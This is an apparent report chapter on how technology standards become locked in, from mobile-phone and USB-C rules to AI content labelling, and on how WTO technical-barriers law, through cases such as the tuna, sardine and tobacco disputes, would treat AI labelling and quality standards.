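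Americans with a CDMA phone could call people with a GSM phone, because the networks connected to each other. Gandal and colleagues argue that connection and coverage mattered more to callers than a common standard. Travellers were an exception, since a CDMA phone did not work in Europe.

Europe chose a standard called WCDMA for third-generation (3G) networks before the equipment existed, and the EU required 3G services by the end of 2002. No operator in the member states met the deadline with WCDMA. By January 2003, the rival CDMA2000 had almost 32 million subscribers worldwide and WCDMA had 160,000. Gandal and colleagues warned that Europe's policy might prove very costly. The early gap was partly because operators with CDMA networks could upgrade to CDMA2000 cheaply, while WCDMA was incompatible with all earlier networks. WCDMA later overtook its rival. Both 3G standards used coding methods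 derived from CDMA, which Europe's own rules had kept out of its second-generation networks, so Europe benefited from competition between standards that it had not allowed at home.

### Who pays for the next generation?

Cabral and Salant (2014) argue in *Evolving technologies and standards regulation* that a common standard can also discourage research by encouraging free riding. They model two firms that invest in reaching the next generation of a technology. If the firms already share a standard, both benefit from any improvement, whoever paid for it. If each has its own standard, a firm that gets ahead can negotiate the next common standard from a stronger position and take more than half of the gains.

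Their formulas can be filled in with invented figures. Suppose that reaching the next generation is worth 0.5 to each firm when they share it equally, and that being ahead in negotiations moves another 0.1 from the slower firm to the faster one. Each firm chooses its chance of success, *p*, and a higher chance costs more. In the model it raises *p* until *p* equals the expected benefit of success:

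```
Shared standard:      p = 0.5 × (1 − p)             so p = 0.33
Separate standards:   p = 0.6 × (1 − p) + 0.1 × p   so p = 0.40
```

With a shared standard, a firm's success matters only if its rival fails. With separate standards, success is worth more when the rival fails, and it still keeps the firm from being the weaker negotiator when the rival succeeds. The chance that at least one firm succeeds in a given period is 56% with a shared standard and 64% with separate standards.

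According to a 2009 draft of the paper, the argument holds only if separate standards cost the firms little in the meantime and the leader does not earn much more than the laggard. If incompatibility harms consumers enough, a mandate can leave them better off. Cabral and Salant did not test their theory on phone companies' research spending.

In their model, the firms agree on a common standard as soon as one of them reaches the next generation. The argument is therefore only against standardising too early. High-definition television is a similar case. Gandal and colleagues report that Japan and Europe committed to a system at a very early stage, while the United States let rivals compete before it chose. They also report that most observers think the American prototype was better as a result.

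### A technology in an annex

The EU's common charger rule, Directive (EU) 2022/2380, names a technology in law and provides a way to change it. Since 28 December 2024, phones, tablets, cameras, headphones and several other devices that charge by cable have needed a USB-C port to go on sale in the EU. Laptops followed on 28 April 2026. Devices that charge at higher power must also support USB Power Delivery, a shared method for a device and its charger to agree on the voltage.

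The European Commission had tried a voluntary agreement first. In 2009 the main phone makers promised to support an older connector, micro-USB. The number of charger types fell, but Apple kept its own connector and relied on an adaptor. If the EU had passed a law in 2009 instead, it would probably have required micro-USB, five years before engineers finished the specification for USB-C.

An annex to the EU's law on radio equipment specifies the port and the charging method. The Commission can amend this annex by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within two months. It can add or remove types of device and change the technical specifications to reflect scientific and technological progress. It must also review the market regularly. In June 2023, 18 months before the first devices had to comply,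 it amended the annex to replace references to the 2021 editions of two USB standards with references to the 2022 editions.

This update was easy because the new editions described the same connector. Adopting a different connector would be harder. The law allows additional ways of charging, but a phone has little room for a second port, so in practice the minimum requirement excludes most rival connectors. A manufacturer with a better plug would have to prove it outside the EU or on devices the rule does not cover. It could also sell a phone without a charging port, since the rule does not apply to devices that charge only wirelessly.

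### Which parts of AI standards are costly to change?

The main AI standards differ in how much their users depend on each other, and this matters more for lock-in than how detailed their text is.

| Part of a standard | What a company has to change | Who else has to change | What could keep the old version in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AIGC" metadata field | A few lines of code | Every platform and checking tool that reads the field | Platforms' software and the files already in circulation |
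| Rule on visible labels | The label's wording, size or position | Almost nobody | The time needed to amend the rule |
| Quality management system | Procedures, training, records and audits | Auditors and authorities | Money already spent, and the presumption of conformity |
| Safety test | Test questions, scoring and sometimes the model | Testing bodies and regulators | The wish to compare new results with old ones |

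**Metadata** is the closest of the four to the two-firm example, because a label is useful only if other companies can read it. As with typewriters, one side can change more easily than the other. A generator can write a new field after a software update, but the field is useless until platforms can read it. Unlike a charging port, a metadata field takes up almost no space, so companies could write an old and a new field side by side for years. The string for Lanhe, the fictional image-generator company, is 164 characters long, so a billion of them would take up about 164 gigabytes and fit on one laptop. GB 45438-2025 requires the "AIGC" field but does not forbid a C2PA record or a watermark in the same file, so it allows experiments that Europe's GSM rules did not.

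Mandating a watermark would carry more risk of lock-in than mandating a metadata format. Watermarking methods are still improving, and a law that named one would give companies less reason to develop others. Cabral and Salant make a similar argument about phones. Their case for letting standards compete is weaker for metadata, because there is little left to invent and a platform that cannot read a label may not show one to its users.

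**Visible labels** are the easiest to replace. Lanhe could change "AI生成" to another phrase in an afternoon, and viewers would understand it because it is ordinary language. Symbols that people have to learn are harder to change because officials would have to teach the public the replacement. These include the Morse code rhythm that the Chinese standard allows for audio and the EU icon, which will take time to become familiar.

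**Management systems** are expensive to change but do little to lock in a technology. Feldmann, the fictional company that sells hiring software, gains almost nothing when a competitor adopts the same quality system, so the increasing returns in Arthur's model are mostly absent. Feldmann would still have to pay for new procedures, training and audits if EN 18286 changed substantially. The presumption of conformity also gives it a reason to keep the cited edition, even if it knows a better way of working. Both discourage changes to the company's paperwork, but Feldmann can still replace the model inside its software at any time.

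**Safety tests** are easy to rewrite but harder to replace, because a score is more useful when every model has taken the same test. Each laboratory therefore has a reason to keep the test that the others use, though running the old and new tests together for a time can reduce this problem. The pass mark is harder to change, because a company that has tuned its model to reach 90% under GB/T 45654-2025 would oppose a stricter test, and regulators would have to decide what to do about services they had already approved. An outdated test could let a dangerous model pass, a more serious problem than an outdated label, which mainly inconveniences viewers.

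Faveri and colleagues note that rule-makers who copy existing AI rules make regulation simpler overall but further entrench those rules. If ten countries adopted the "AIGC" field, companies would have fewer formats to support, but China would find it harder to replace the field later. However, a mandate does not always establish a technology, as China found when it tried to require its own security standard for Wi-Fi.

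### When companies' own formats become the standard

A technology can become locked in even when it is left to the market. In Arthur's model, this happens without any government or company trying to cause it. Real formats often have owners, and Farrell and Saloner found that a temporary price cut can keep a competitor out permanently. The developer of a watermark could offer its detector free to social networks until they had built their moderation systems around it, then charge for it or limit access. A rival with a better watermark would have to persuade each network to add another detector.

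Some fragmentation of this kind already exists. Meta, for example, uses the IPTC metadata field. While a committee works on a common format, each company has time to build its own user base.

AI agents are at an earlier stage. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and other companies have adopted it. If most developers build on MCP, the designer of a safer protocol will face the problem in the two-firm example, because anyone who switches alone loses connections. China has issued only guidance on connecting agents, which avoids fixing the wrong protocol in law but does not stop the market from settling on one.

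Governments can reduce this risk without choosing a format. They can require companies to publish what others need to read their marks, or to provide a free detector, as California does for large providers. A network could then support several companies' marks at once, and a better mark would become useful with fewer adopters.

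## When does WTO law treat a standard as mandatory?

When a government makes a label compulsory, its trading partners may object as well as companies. The WTO's TBT Agreement distinguishes technical regulations, which are mandatory, from standards, which are voluntary, but it is sometimes hard to tell which category a document belongs to. In a dispute over tins of tuna, the WTO treated the rules for a label as mandatory even though sellers could leave the label off.

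### Why the classification matters

Article 2 of the TBT Agreement sets the duties for technical regulations. A government must:

- treat imports no less favourably than similar domestic products, or similar products from any other country;
- restrict trade no more than necessary for a legitimate objective, such as preventing deception or protecting health;
- set performance requirements instead of design requirements where appropriate;
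- publish and notify drafts that depart from international standards and may significantly affect trade.

Standards come under the Code of Good Practice in Annex 3 of the WTO's *TBT Agreement*. Many of the Code's rules resemble those in Article 2. A standards body that accepts the Code must not discriminate against foreign products or create unnecessary obstacles to trade. It should also prefer performance requirements, avoid duplicating other bodies' work and publish what it is doing.

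The Code is weaker mainly because governments must ensure compliance only by their own central standards bodies, while for private bodies they need only take reasonable measures. A ministry's technical regulation that discriminates against imports is itself a breach, but if a private committee's standard does the same, the complaining country has to show that the government failed to do what it reasonably could.

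A measure outside the TBT Agreement may still breach the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's basic treaty on goods, but *WTO Seal Products Case* describes the TBT Agreement as generally harder to comply with because it adds direct tests of necessity and has no general list of exceptions. A government defending a measure therefore has a reason to argue that the measure is not a technical regulation.

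### The three-part test

The Appellate Body, which hears appeals against the rulings of WTO panels, first interpreted the definition in *EC – Asbestos* (2001), Canada's challenge to a French ban on asbestos. The panel had considered the ban separately from its exceptions. The Appellate Body treated them as a single measure and, according to the WTO's summary, found that it was a technical regulation. In *EC – Sardines* (2002) it set out three conditions:

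1. **The document applies to an identifiable product or group of products.** It need not name them. The French ban covered anything containing asbestos, which was specific enough.
2. **It lays down one or more product characteristics.** These can be positive or negative, so "must not contain asbestos" counts. They include the way a product is presented or identified, as well as its physical properties.
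3. **Compliance is mandatory.**

The definition also covers documents that deal only with labelling, "as they apply to a product, process or production method". This wording matters for AI because an AI label describes how an image was made, and a generated image can look the same as a photograph.

*EC – Seal Products* (2014) limited the second condition. The EU had banned seal products, except those from hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities or from hunts to manage marine resources. The panel found that the ban set a negative product characteristic, as in the asbestos case. The Appellate Body agreed that a ban on products containing seal could be viewed that way, as ABlawg (2014), a Canadian law blog, explains. But it decided that the main feature of the measure as a whole was a set of conditions about the hunter and the hunt. It reversed the panel because these are not product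 characteristics.

The Appellate Body added that rules on production methods count only if they are sufficiently connected to a product's characteristics. It did not decide whether the seal rules had that connection. The article *What is a "Technical Regulation" in the TBT Agreement?* calls the outcome arbitrary. The criticism is reasonable, since both bans were about what a product contained and both had exceptions. The difference was that the seal exceptions depended on who killed the animal and why.

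### The "dolphin-safe" label

In the eastern Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins. Some crews chase the dolphins and encircle them with a net to catch the tuna below, a method called "setting on dolphins". Under US law, tuna that large vessels caught with such nets in this region could carry a "dolphin-safe" label only if the captain and an approved observer certified that the crew had not set on dolphins at any time during the voyage, and that no dolphin had died or been seriously injured when the crew caught the tuna.

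In *US – Tuna II (Mexico)*, Mexico challenged the US rules on dolphin-safe labels for tuna. Shops could sell tuna without the label, but a tin that did not meet the conditions could not mention dolphins, porpoises or marine mammals at all, even truthfully. At least two-thirds of Mexico's purse-seine tuna fleet fished by setting on dolphins, a method US boats had given up by 1994. Mexico followed an international agreement that allowed the method with safeguards and provided its own dolphin-safe label.

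In 2011 two of the three panel members found that the US rules on dolphin-safe tuna labels were a technical regulation, because they were legally binding and left sellers no other way to tell customers that their tuna was dolphin-safe. The third member disagreed, reasoning that a labelling scheme is mandatory if a product needs the label to reach the market and voluntary otherwise. The US rules did not require the label or any fishing method.

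On appeal, the United States agreed with the dissenting member and added two arguments. The first was that voluntary labels can also have legally enforceable conditions, since a government may punish anyone who uses an organic logo falsely. The second was that the TBT Agreement neither requires a technical regulation to be the only set of rules on its subject nor bars a standard from being the only set.

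In its 2012 report, the Appellate Body accepted that binding and enforceable conditions are not enough to make a label's rules a technical regulation, because a standard can have them too. But it rejected the idea that a rule is mandatory only if sellers need the label to sell the product, because the definition of a technical regulation does not mention market access. It also pointed to *EC – Sardines*, where European rules reserved the name "preserved sardines" for one species. Those rules were a technical regulation even though sellers could offer other species under other names.

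The Appellate Body based its decision on the particular features of the US rules. Congress and federal agencies had made the rules, which set a single legal definition of "dolphin-safe" and banned any label on the subject that did not meet it. The authorities did not have to prove that a label was misleading, because breaking the conditions was itself an offence. In the Appellate Body's words, the measure covered "the entire field" of what dolphin-safe meant for tuna.

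The dissenting member's test is easier to apply, because a company or official only has to ask whether a product can be sold without the label. The Appellate Body's approach depends on the circumstances and does not specify how much each feature counts, so governments cannot always predict the result. But under the dissenting member's test, a government could control every claim on a subject and avoid Article 2 by letting sellers make no claim. Trujillo (2012), in *The Tuna-Dolphin Encore*, warned while the appeal was pending that the panel majority's reasoning could turn virtually any state document with conditions into a technical regulation. The Appellate Body's reasoning is narrower. If a ministry owned a logo and set conditions for using it, but let competitors make similar claims under their own logos, its scheme would probably still be a standard.

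Mexico had also argued that the label was mandatory in practice, whatever its legal status. The Appellate Body did not need to rule on this, so the case does not settle whether commercial pressure alone can make a standard mandatory.

The classification meant that Article 2 applied, and the Appellate Body found that the US rules treated Mexican tuna less favourably. The United States changed the rules, but a compliance panel ruled against the new version in 2015. The United States changed them again in March 2016. In May 2017, Mexico won permission to retaliate against up to $163 million of US trade a year, a figure based on the rules as they stood in 2013, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR).

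By then the 2016 version was under review. Two panels upheld it in October 2017 (Raja, 2017, *US "dolphin-safe" tuna labelling regime held to be WTO-consistent*), and the Appellate Body rejected Mexico's appeal in December 2018. Both sides had accepted that the 2016 rules were a technical regulation. The United States thus lost the argument about classification but kept its label, after years of making the rules fairer.

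### Four AI documents under the test

The features that mattered in the tuna case separate the main AI documents fairly clearly.

| Document | Who gives it effect | Other ways to comply |
|---|---|---|
| GB 45438-2025 | Chinese regulators | None, though companies may add other marks |
| EN 18286 | The European Commission, by citing it | Any method that meets the AI Act |
| EU labelling code | The Commission and the AI Board, by judging it adequate | Any method that meets Article 50 |
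| C2PA specification | Companies that adopt it | Any format |

GB 45438-2025 would satisfy even the dissenting panel member, because a company that must label its content cannot lawfully offer it to the public unlabelled. One objection China could raise is that the label depends on how a company made the content, much as the seal rules depended on the hunt. This objection is weak because the definition covers labelling requirements for production methods, and all three panel members in the tuna case accepted that it covered a rule about catching fish. However, the United States did not appeal that point, so the Appellate Body never ruled on it. Trujillo also cites a 1995 WTO Secretariat note, according to which many of the treaty's negotiators had wanted to leave out methods unrelated to a product's characteristics.

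China's other objection would be that the products are not identifiable. In *EC – Asbestos* the Appellate Body reasoned that nobody could enforce a rule without knowing which products it covered, and a generated picture without metadata can look like any other. But the company that runs the generator knows what it made, so regulators can enforce the rule against that company. Enforcing it against platforms would be harder, because they often have to guess whether a picture was generated.

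The Commission requests, checks and cites **harmonised standards** such as EN 18286, and the EU's Court of Justice treats a cited standard as part of EU law. Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, providers of some biometric systems must also pay for an independent assessment if they depart from the standards. Still, the Act lets firms comply in other ways, so a harmonised standard is probably not a technical regulation. A trading partner would have a better case against the Act itself, which is mandatory.

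The argument that a standard is mandatory in practice is stronger against China's recommended standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, than against standards under the EU's AI Act, because the Act guarantees firms another way to comply, while a Chinese service that falls below the 90% pass mark for answers may not get approval. Governments already argue about this at the WTO. Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, describes a US objection that a Chinese draft standard on vehicle cybersecurity would become a requirement in practice. When China objected to a European cybersecurity standard, the EU replied that it was voluntary and that firms without certification would face no significant consequences.

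The EU's labelling code has less legal effect than a harmonised standard, and companies are just as free to comply in other ways. It may not even be a standard under the WTO's TBT Agreement, whose definition requires approval by a "recognised body". The definition does not require consensus, so the code would not be excluded just because independent experts wrote it. But the Commission and the AI Board approved it as a way to comply with one law, and neither is a standards body in the usual sense. A government that objected to EU labelling would do better to challenge the binding duties in Article 50.

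C2PA is the clearest example of a standard that WTO law would not treat as mandatory, because WTO agreements bind governments. If every large social network refused pictures without a C2PA record, foreign companies might lose access to much of the market, but no WTO member would have imposed the condition. A complaining country could argue that the United States must take reasonable measures to make C2PA follow the Code of Good Practice. It would first have to show that the Agreement covers a consortium whose steering members join by invitation as a standards body.

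The position would change if a government made C2PA the only way to support a claim. For example, a country might let camera makers and publishers stay silent about where pictures come from, but ban the words "authentic photograph" on printed products unless a C2PA record supports them. Businesses could still leave the words off, just as they could sell tuna without calling it dolphin-safe. But after *US – Tuna II*, the rule would probably be a technical regulation because it sets the only conditions for making the claim.

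The United States also argued that retailers and shoppers, not its law, kept Mexican tuna off the shelves, but the Appellate Body answered that the law controlled access to a label that customers valued.

### Goods or services?

The TBT Agreement covers only goods. Most AI labelling rules, including China's, bind companies that run chatbots, image generators and social networks. These are normally services, which come under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). So although GB 45438-2025 is mandatory, a panel might never apply the three-part test to most of what it covers.

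The duties under the GATS are lighter. A WTO member must treat services from all other members alike. It must also treat them no worse than its own, but only in the sectors listed in its commitments. The GATS rules on technical standards are also less developed than Article 2. If a country's labelling standard favoured domestic image generators, a foreign competitor's government would therefore have to check what that country had promised for the relevant kind of online service.

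WTO members have never agreed whether digital downloads, such as a generated picture, are goods or services. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo, 2024) lists whether AI fits the TBT framework among the main unsolved problems.

In practice, governments often take digital issues to the WTO's TBT Committee. Lachmann found that 47 trade concerns about the intangible features of digital products had been raised there by summer 2025, but only six in the WTO's Council for Trade in Services. The Republic of Korea once argued that its standard for wireless internet software was a technical interface standard and belonged under the GATS. Lachmann finds few such objections, none of them recent. The EU notified its draft AI Act to the TBT Committee in 2021, and when China criticised the draft there, the EU responded to the substance of the criticism.

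This is stronger evidence of what governments are willing to discuss than of what the treaty covers. A government loses little by answering questions in a committee that cannot rule against it, and it might argue differently in a formal dispute. China once told the Committee that it had notified a regulation only "to show good will". Lachmann also cautions that few countries have taken part in these discussions.

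### When AI comes inside a product

The problem largely disappears when AI is part of a physical product. Suppose a country required every camera on sale to write an "AIGC" field into pictures that its software had altered. Cameras are identifiable goods, writing the field would be a product characteristic, and compliance would be mandatory. The same reasoning applies to software in cars, toys and medical devices.

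Russia required sellers to pre-install Russian programs on certain devices and, according to Lachmann, denied that this was a technical regulation. The United States replied that the mandatory programs were product characteristics. The American argument seems stronger, because changing a phone's software changes the product the buyer receives.

Rules about the company that makes the product are harder to classify. Suppose a manufacturer sells a factory robot that contains AI and is high-risk under the AI Act. A minimum level of accuracy is a characteristic of the robot. Rules on training data concern how the manufacturer built the robot, but they affect how it behaves, so they probably have the connection that the Appellate Body required in *EC – Seal Products*. The duty to divide responsibilities clearly among managers is closer to the rules on who may hunt seals. A panel would consider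 the Act as a whole, as the Appellate Body did with the seal rules, and decide which of these features was the main one.

A later ruling may help a government argue that the TBT Agreement covers such rules. In *EU – Palm Oil (Malaysia)*, a 2024 panel found that EU conditions for counting a biofuel as renewable energy laid down product characteristics, although they did not define the fuel itself. By analogy, a panel might accept that meeting the Act's conditions for a trustworthy system is a characteristic of a robot.

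Many products combine goods and services. A phone may send a user's request to a server, which generates the picture and adds the label. A rule for phone makers would come under the TBT Agreement, and a rule for the company that runs the server would more naturally come under the GATS, even if both required the same label on the same picture. A dispute could clarify the boundary, but the Appellate Body has not functioned since the end of 2019. Lachmann notes that a government that loses before a panel can now appeal to the Appellate Body and leave the case undecided.

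## When may a state depart from an international standard?

Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement requires governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations for goods, if those standards exist or are almost complete. A government may depart from a standard that would be an "ineffective or inappropriate" way to achieve a legitimate objective, for example because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. A humid country might need tougher damp tests for electrical goods. A country that wants AI labels to survive screenshots might reject a standard that covers only metadata, but Azevedo notes that, as of 2024, no WTO ruling had interpreted the clause on technological problems.

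Under Article 2.5, WTO judges presume that a regulation does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it is in accordance with a relevant international standard and pursues an objective named in Article 2.2. The named objectives are national security, the prevention of deceptive practices, and the protection of health, safety, animals, plants or the environment. The presumption does not cover claims of discrimination, and a complaining country can rebut it.

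A label that warns people about AI-generated pictures could qualify for the presumption because it aims to prevent deception. The EU's AI Act is a harder case. The EU told the WTO that the Act's objectives included consumer protection, health and safety, and Azevedo suggests that it could therefore benefit from the presumption. But the Act also protects fundamental rights such as privacy and equal treatment. Protecting these rights may be a legitimate objective, since the list in Article 2.2 is open, but the presumption in Article 2.5 covers only the objectives on that list.

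### Peru's sardines

The leading case on Article 2.4 is *EC – Sardines*, which Peru brought against the European Communities, as the EU was then known at the WTO. According to the Appellate Body's report, the WTO's *European Communities* (2002), a 1989 European regulation reserved the name "preserved sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly in the Mediterranean, the Black Sea and the eastern North Atlantic. Peru exported a related Pacific fish, *Sardinops sagax*, which could not be sold under that name.

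The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a United Nations body that sets food standards, had a standard for 21 species of fish. It reserved the plain name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus* but let sellers use it for the other 20 with a qualifier, such as a country or region, so Peru could have sold "Peruvian sardines".

The Europeans argued that their regulation dealt only with *Sardina pilchardus*, so the Codex rules on other fish were irrelevant. The Appellate Body compared this to claiming that a minimum driving age of 16 has nothing to do with 15-year-olds. The Europeans also argued that they had followed the Codex clause on the plain name, but the Appellate Body held that a government must consider every part of a standard that deals with the subject of its regulation. It did not define "basis" exactly, but ruled that a standard cannot be the basis for a regulation that contradicts it.

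The Appellate Body also required Peru to prove that the Codex standard was both effective, meaning capable of achieving the European objectives, and appropriate, meaning suitable for them. This reversed the panel, which had put the burden of proof on the Europeans because they knew their own objectives best. Peru could obtain the information it needed because the TBT Agreement obliges governments to explain their regulations on request.

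Peru won anyway. The Europeans said they wanted to protect consumers, but the panel was not persuaded that consumers in most member states had always associated "sardines" only with *Sardina pilchardus*. A name such as "Peruvian sardines" would also tell buyers that the fish was different. In 2003 the EU changed its rules to let sellers call other species sardines if they added the scientific name.

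The European regulation predated the TBT Agreement, but the Appellate Body applied Article 2.4 to it. A country that regulates AI early may therefore have to reconsider its rules when an international standard appears.

### Applying the sardines ruling to AI

Suppose that a country recognises only the "AIGC" metadata field and bans all other machine-readable labels, and that ISO has published a standard for a different field. The country could not claim that its rule is unrelated to the other field, because the rule bans it. China's GB 45438-2025 is less open to challenge because it allows other marks in the same file, which avoids a direct contradiction. But the Appellate Body also wrote that a "very strong and very close relationship" must exist between a regulation and its basis.

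The international standard closest to China's GB 45438-2025 is probably JPEG Trust, a framework for recording where a picture came from and how people changed it. ISO and IEC published its first part in January 2025, a month before China issued its standard. A complaining country would have to prove that JPEG Trust could achieve China's objectives. Proving this would be difficult for the visible labels, which the framework does not prescribe, and easier for the metadata.

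The burden of proof would also help the EU defend its decision not to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's quality management duty. The European Commission found that the standard's concept of risk did not fit the Act. A complaining country could reply that ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess effects on people. But the country would still have to show that the standard protects job applicants as well as the EU intends, even though it lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

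### Whose standards count as international?

The TBT Agreement does not list the bodies that write international standards, so governments can argue about which ones qualify. In 2000 the TBT Committee, in which all WTO members take part, agreed six principles for such bodies:

- **Transparency:** the body publishes its plans and drafts and leaves time for comments.
- **Openness:** the relevant bodies of all WTO members can join and take part at every stage.
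- **Impartiality and consensus:** the process does not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions, and tries to reconcile conflicting arguments.
- **Effectiveness and relevance:** standards meet the needs of markets and regulators.
- **Coherence:** the body avoids duplicating the work of others.
- **Development dimension:** developing countries get real opportunities to take part.

The Appellate Body relied on this decision in *US – Tuna II*, the dispute over dolphin-safe labels. Mexico argued that the United States should have based its rules on the definition of "dolphin-safe" in an international agreement on dolphin conservation. A new country could join that agreement only if the existing parties decided by consensus to invite it. The Appellate Body ruled in 2012 that the agreement was not open enough for its definition to count as an international standard. It added that the invitation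 requirement would not have been an obstacle if every country that asked had been invited automatically.

| Body | Who can join | Likely status of its standards |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | One national body from any country | International |
| CEN and CENELEC | National bodies from the EU and some nearby countries | Regional |
| C2PA | Any organisation at the lower levels, but only invited ones on the Steering Committee | Probably not international |

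ISO and IEC clearly pass the test of openness. They do less well on the development dimension, because Azevedo finds that SC 42, their AI committee, has few members from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia. This probably does not disqualify their standards, since the Appellate Body asks whether countries can join rather than how many do. A country also could not easily dismiss ISO/IEC 42001 because it had voted against it. In *EC – Sardines*, the Appellate Body held that the TBT Agreement covers international standards even if they were not adopted by consensus, although its later reliance on the six principles may have reopened that question.

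CEN and CENELEC do not admit national bodies from Brazil or Japan as full members, so EN 18286, the European quality management standard for AI providers, is a regional standard. Other countries have no duty to use it, and the EU cannot rely on it for the presumption in Article 2.5. The EU could use that presumption if European standards copied ISO ones, so the European committee gave up a possible legal defence, as well as a common text, when it declined to develop two key AI standards jointly with ISO and IEC.

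Like the dolphin agreement, C2PA is not open enough, because openness has to extend to policy decisions and its Steering Committee makes those. A country could therefore ignore the C2PA format without breaching Article 2.4. If ISO published the same format as its own standard, the country would have to use it or rely on the exception.

### Labels that burden imports

A government that follows an international standard must still obey Article 2.1's ban on discrimination against imports. WTO judges ask whether a regulation harms the competitive position of imports. If it does, they ask whether the harm comes entirely from a legitimate distinction that the government applies even-handedly.

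*US – COOL* applied this test to labels that showed the origin of meat. A 2008 American law required shops to tell customers which countries their beef and pork came from, based on where each animal was born, raised and slaughtered. The law applied to all meat, but Canada and Mexico complained because slaughterhouses that handled both foreign and American animals had to track them separately, which made it cheaper to buy only American animals.

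In 2012 the Appellate Body accepted that governments may inform consumers about origin, but found that the law discriminated against imported livestock. Farmers and slaughterhouses had to keep detailed records, a burden out of proportion to the information customers received. Some labels listed several countries without showing what had happened in each, and most meat in restaurants and processed foods needed no label.

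The United States responded by requiring more detailed labels, which increased record-keeping, and lost again in 2015. WTO arbitrators then allowed Canada and Mexico to retaliate against about $1 billion of American trade a year, and Congress repealed the labelling requirement for beef and pork.

A compulsory AI label could fail for the same reason. A country might require shops to mark picture books "contains AI images" and keep a record of the tool behind every illustration. If domestic publishers got these records automatically from local image generators while foreign publishers had to compile them by hand, shops would find it cheaper to stock domestic books. Yet customers would see only the label, not the recorded details. The country could strengthen its case by dropping the record requirement or accepting records that foreign tools already produce.

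China's "AIGC" field also holds more information than viewers see, but China could argue that the field is meant to help regulators trace content rather than to inform consumers. Users can obtain copies without a visible label, which could weaken China's case, as the restaurant exemption weakened the United States' case. But a complaining country would first have to show that the rule harmed imports.

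### When is a label more restrictive than necessary?

Article 2.2 forbids states to restrict trade more than necessary, and *Australia – Tobacco Plain Packaging* shows how hard it is to prove a breach. Since December 2012 Australia has required tobacco companies to use drab brown packs with brand names in a uniform typeface. Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia argued that Australia could achieve as much through higher taxes, a higher minimum age for buying tobacco, better anti-smoking campaigns or official vetting of packs.

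In 2018 a panel found that plain packs helped reduce smoking when combined with other measures, and that the complaining countries had not shown that any alternative would be both less restrictive and equally effective. The Appellate Body upheld this result in June 2020.

Australia had also claimed the presumption in Article 2.5, because it had followed guidelines under a World Health Organization treaty on tobacco. According to Azevedo, the panel ruled that a government claiming the presumption must prove that it qualifies, and that "in accordance with" requires a closer match than "as a basis for". The panel rejected the claim partly because the guidelines were not documents for "common and repeated use", as they must be under the TBT Agreement's definition of a standard. A government that bases an AI law on broad statements such as the OECD's AI Principles could face the same objection.

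The evidence that AI labels reduce deception is mixed, but the tobacco case suggests that a government would not have to prove that labels alone are effective. A complaining country would need to propose a better alternative. The most promising would be to accept any machine-readable mark that free software can read, so that a C2PA record could replace the "AIGC" field. The regulating country could reply that platforms miss labels when companies use different formats, as some platforms did with Meta's IPTC field. A panel would have to decide whether better software could solve that problem.

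### Notice and time to adapt

Article 2.9 requires a government to notify a draft regulation that may significantly affect trade if the draft departs from the relevant international standard or no such standard exists. The government must notify early enough to change the text, allow reasonable time for comments and take them into account. The TBT Committee recommends allowing at least 60 days for comments. In an urgent threat to health, safety or security, a government can adopt the regulation first and notify it immediately afterwards.

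ePing, the WTO's public database of notifications, lists the AI Act as G/TBT/N/EU/850, dated 11 November 2021. That was seven months after the Commission proposed the law and more than two years before the EU adopted it, so other governments had time to object. It is unclear whether China notified GB 45438-2025. It could argue that it had no duty to, because the standard mainly covers online services or would not significantly affect trade in goods. TC260, the committee that ran the consultation, did allow the recommended time for comments. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on Mandatory National Standard Labeling method for content*, these were open from 14 September to 13 November 2024.

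Countries classify AI rules differently when they notify them. Azevedo reports that the EU listed the AI Act under information technology, while Kenya put a code of practice for AI applications under electrical machinery. Companies that search the database for rules on their products can therefore miss relevant ones.

Article 2.12 requires a reasonable interval between the publication of a regulation and its entry into force, so that foreign producers can adapt. WTO ministers agreed in 2001 that this normally means at least six months. A United States ban on clove and most other flavoured cigarettes took effect three months after it became law, and Indonesia, the main foreign supplier of clove cigarettes, complained. In *US – Clove Cigarettes* (2012), the Appellate Body ruled that the interval was too short because the United States had not shown that waiting six months would defeat the purpose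 of the ban. It also found discrimination, since the ban spared menthol cigarettes, most of which were American.

GB 45438-2025 took effect just over six months after publication, which would meet the ministers' rule. China's measures on companion-like AI took effect only 96 days after publication, but they govern services, so Article 2.12 may not apply. If the same rules covered talking toys, which are goods, China would need to explain why it could not wait six months.

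Under the TBT Agreement's Code of Good Practice, standards bodies should accept comments for at least 60 days. A trading partner could therefore object to TC260's two-week consultations on its practice guides if the guides counted as standards.

### Raising a concern in committee

Governments settle most disagreements over technical rules without going to a panel. In 2025, WTO members submitted 5,206 notifications to the TBT Committee and raised 40 new specific trade concerns, which are objections in committee to another member's measure. That is less than one new concern per 100 notifications, although members can also object to unnotified measures.

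Locks (2023), in slides on the TBT Committee's work, lists drones, automated vehicles, software, 5G and AI among the subjects of recent notifications. Azevedo estimates that members had notified around 500 measures on digital products by July 2024. Lachmann found that 19 of the 47 concerns about such products in the Committee were directed at China, 16 at the EU and three at the United States. The United States has raised or supported more of these concerns than any other member.

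China first raised the main concern about AI, its objection to the EU's AI Act, in March 2022. It found the Act's definition of an AI system too broad and asked the EU to remove national authorities' power to inspect source code. The EU replied that a broad definition would remain useful as technology changed and was based on the OECD's. Authorities could demand source code only if they gave reasons. From November 2022 China also questioned the conformity assessment rules and the size of the fines, which the EU had modelled on its data protection law.

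China later stopped asking for a narrower definition, and the one in the final Act is still broad. Lachmann sees the exchange as the EU explaining its rules without accepting suggestions, and Azevedo calls such discussions superficial. The public record contains no sign that China's objections changed the Act, though it may understate the effect of these discussions because governments also negotiate in private and rarely publish the results.

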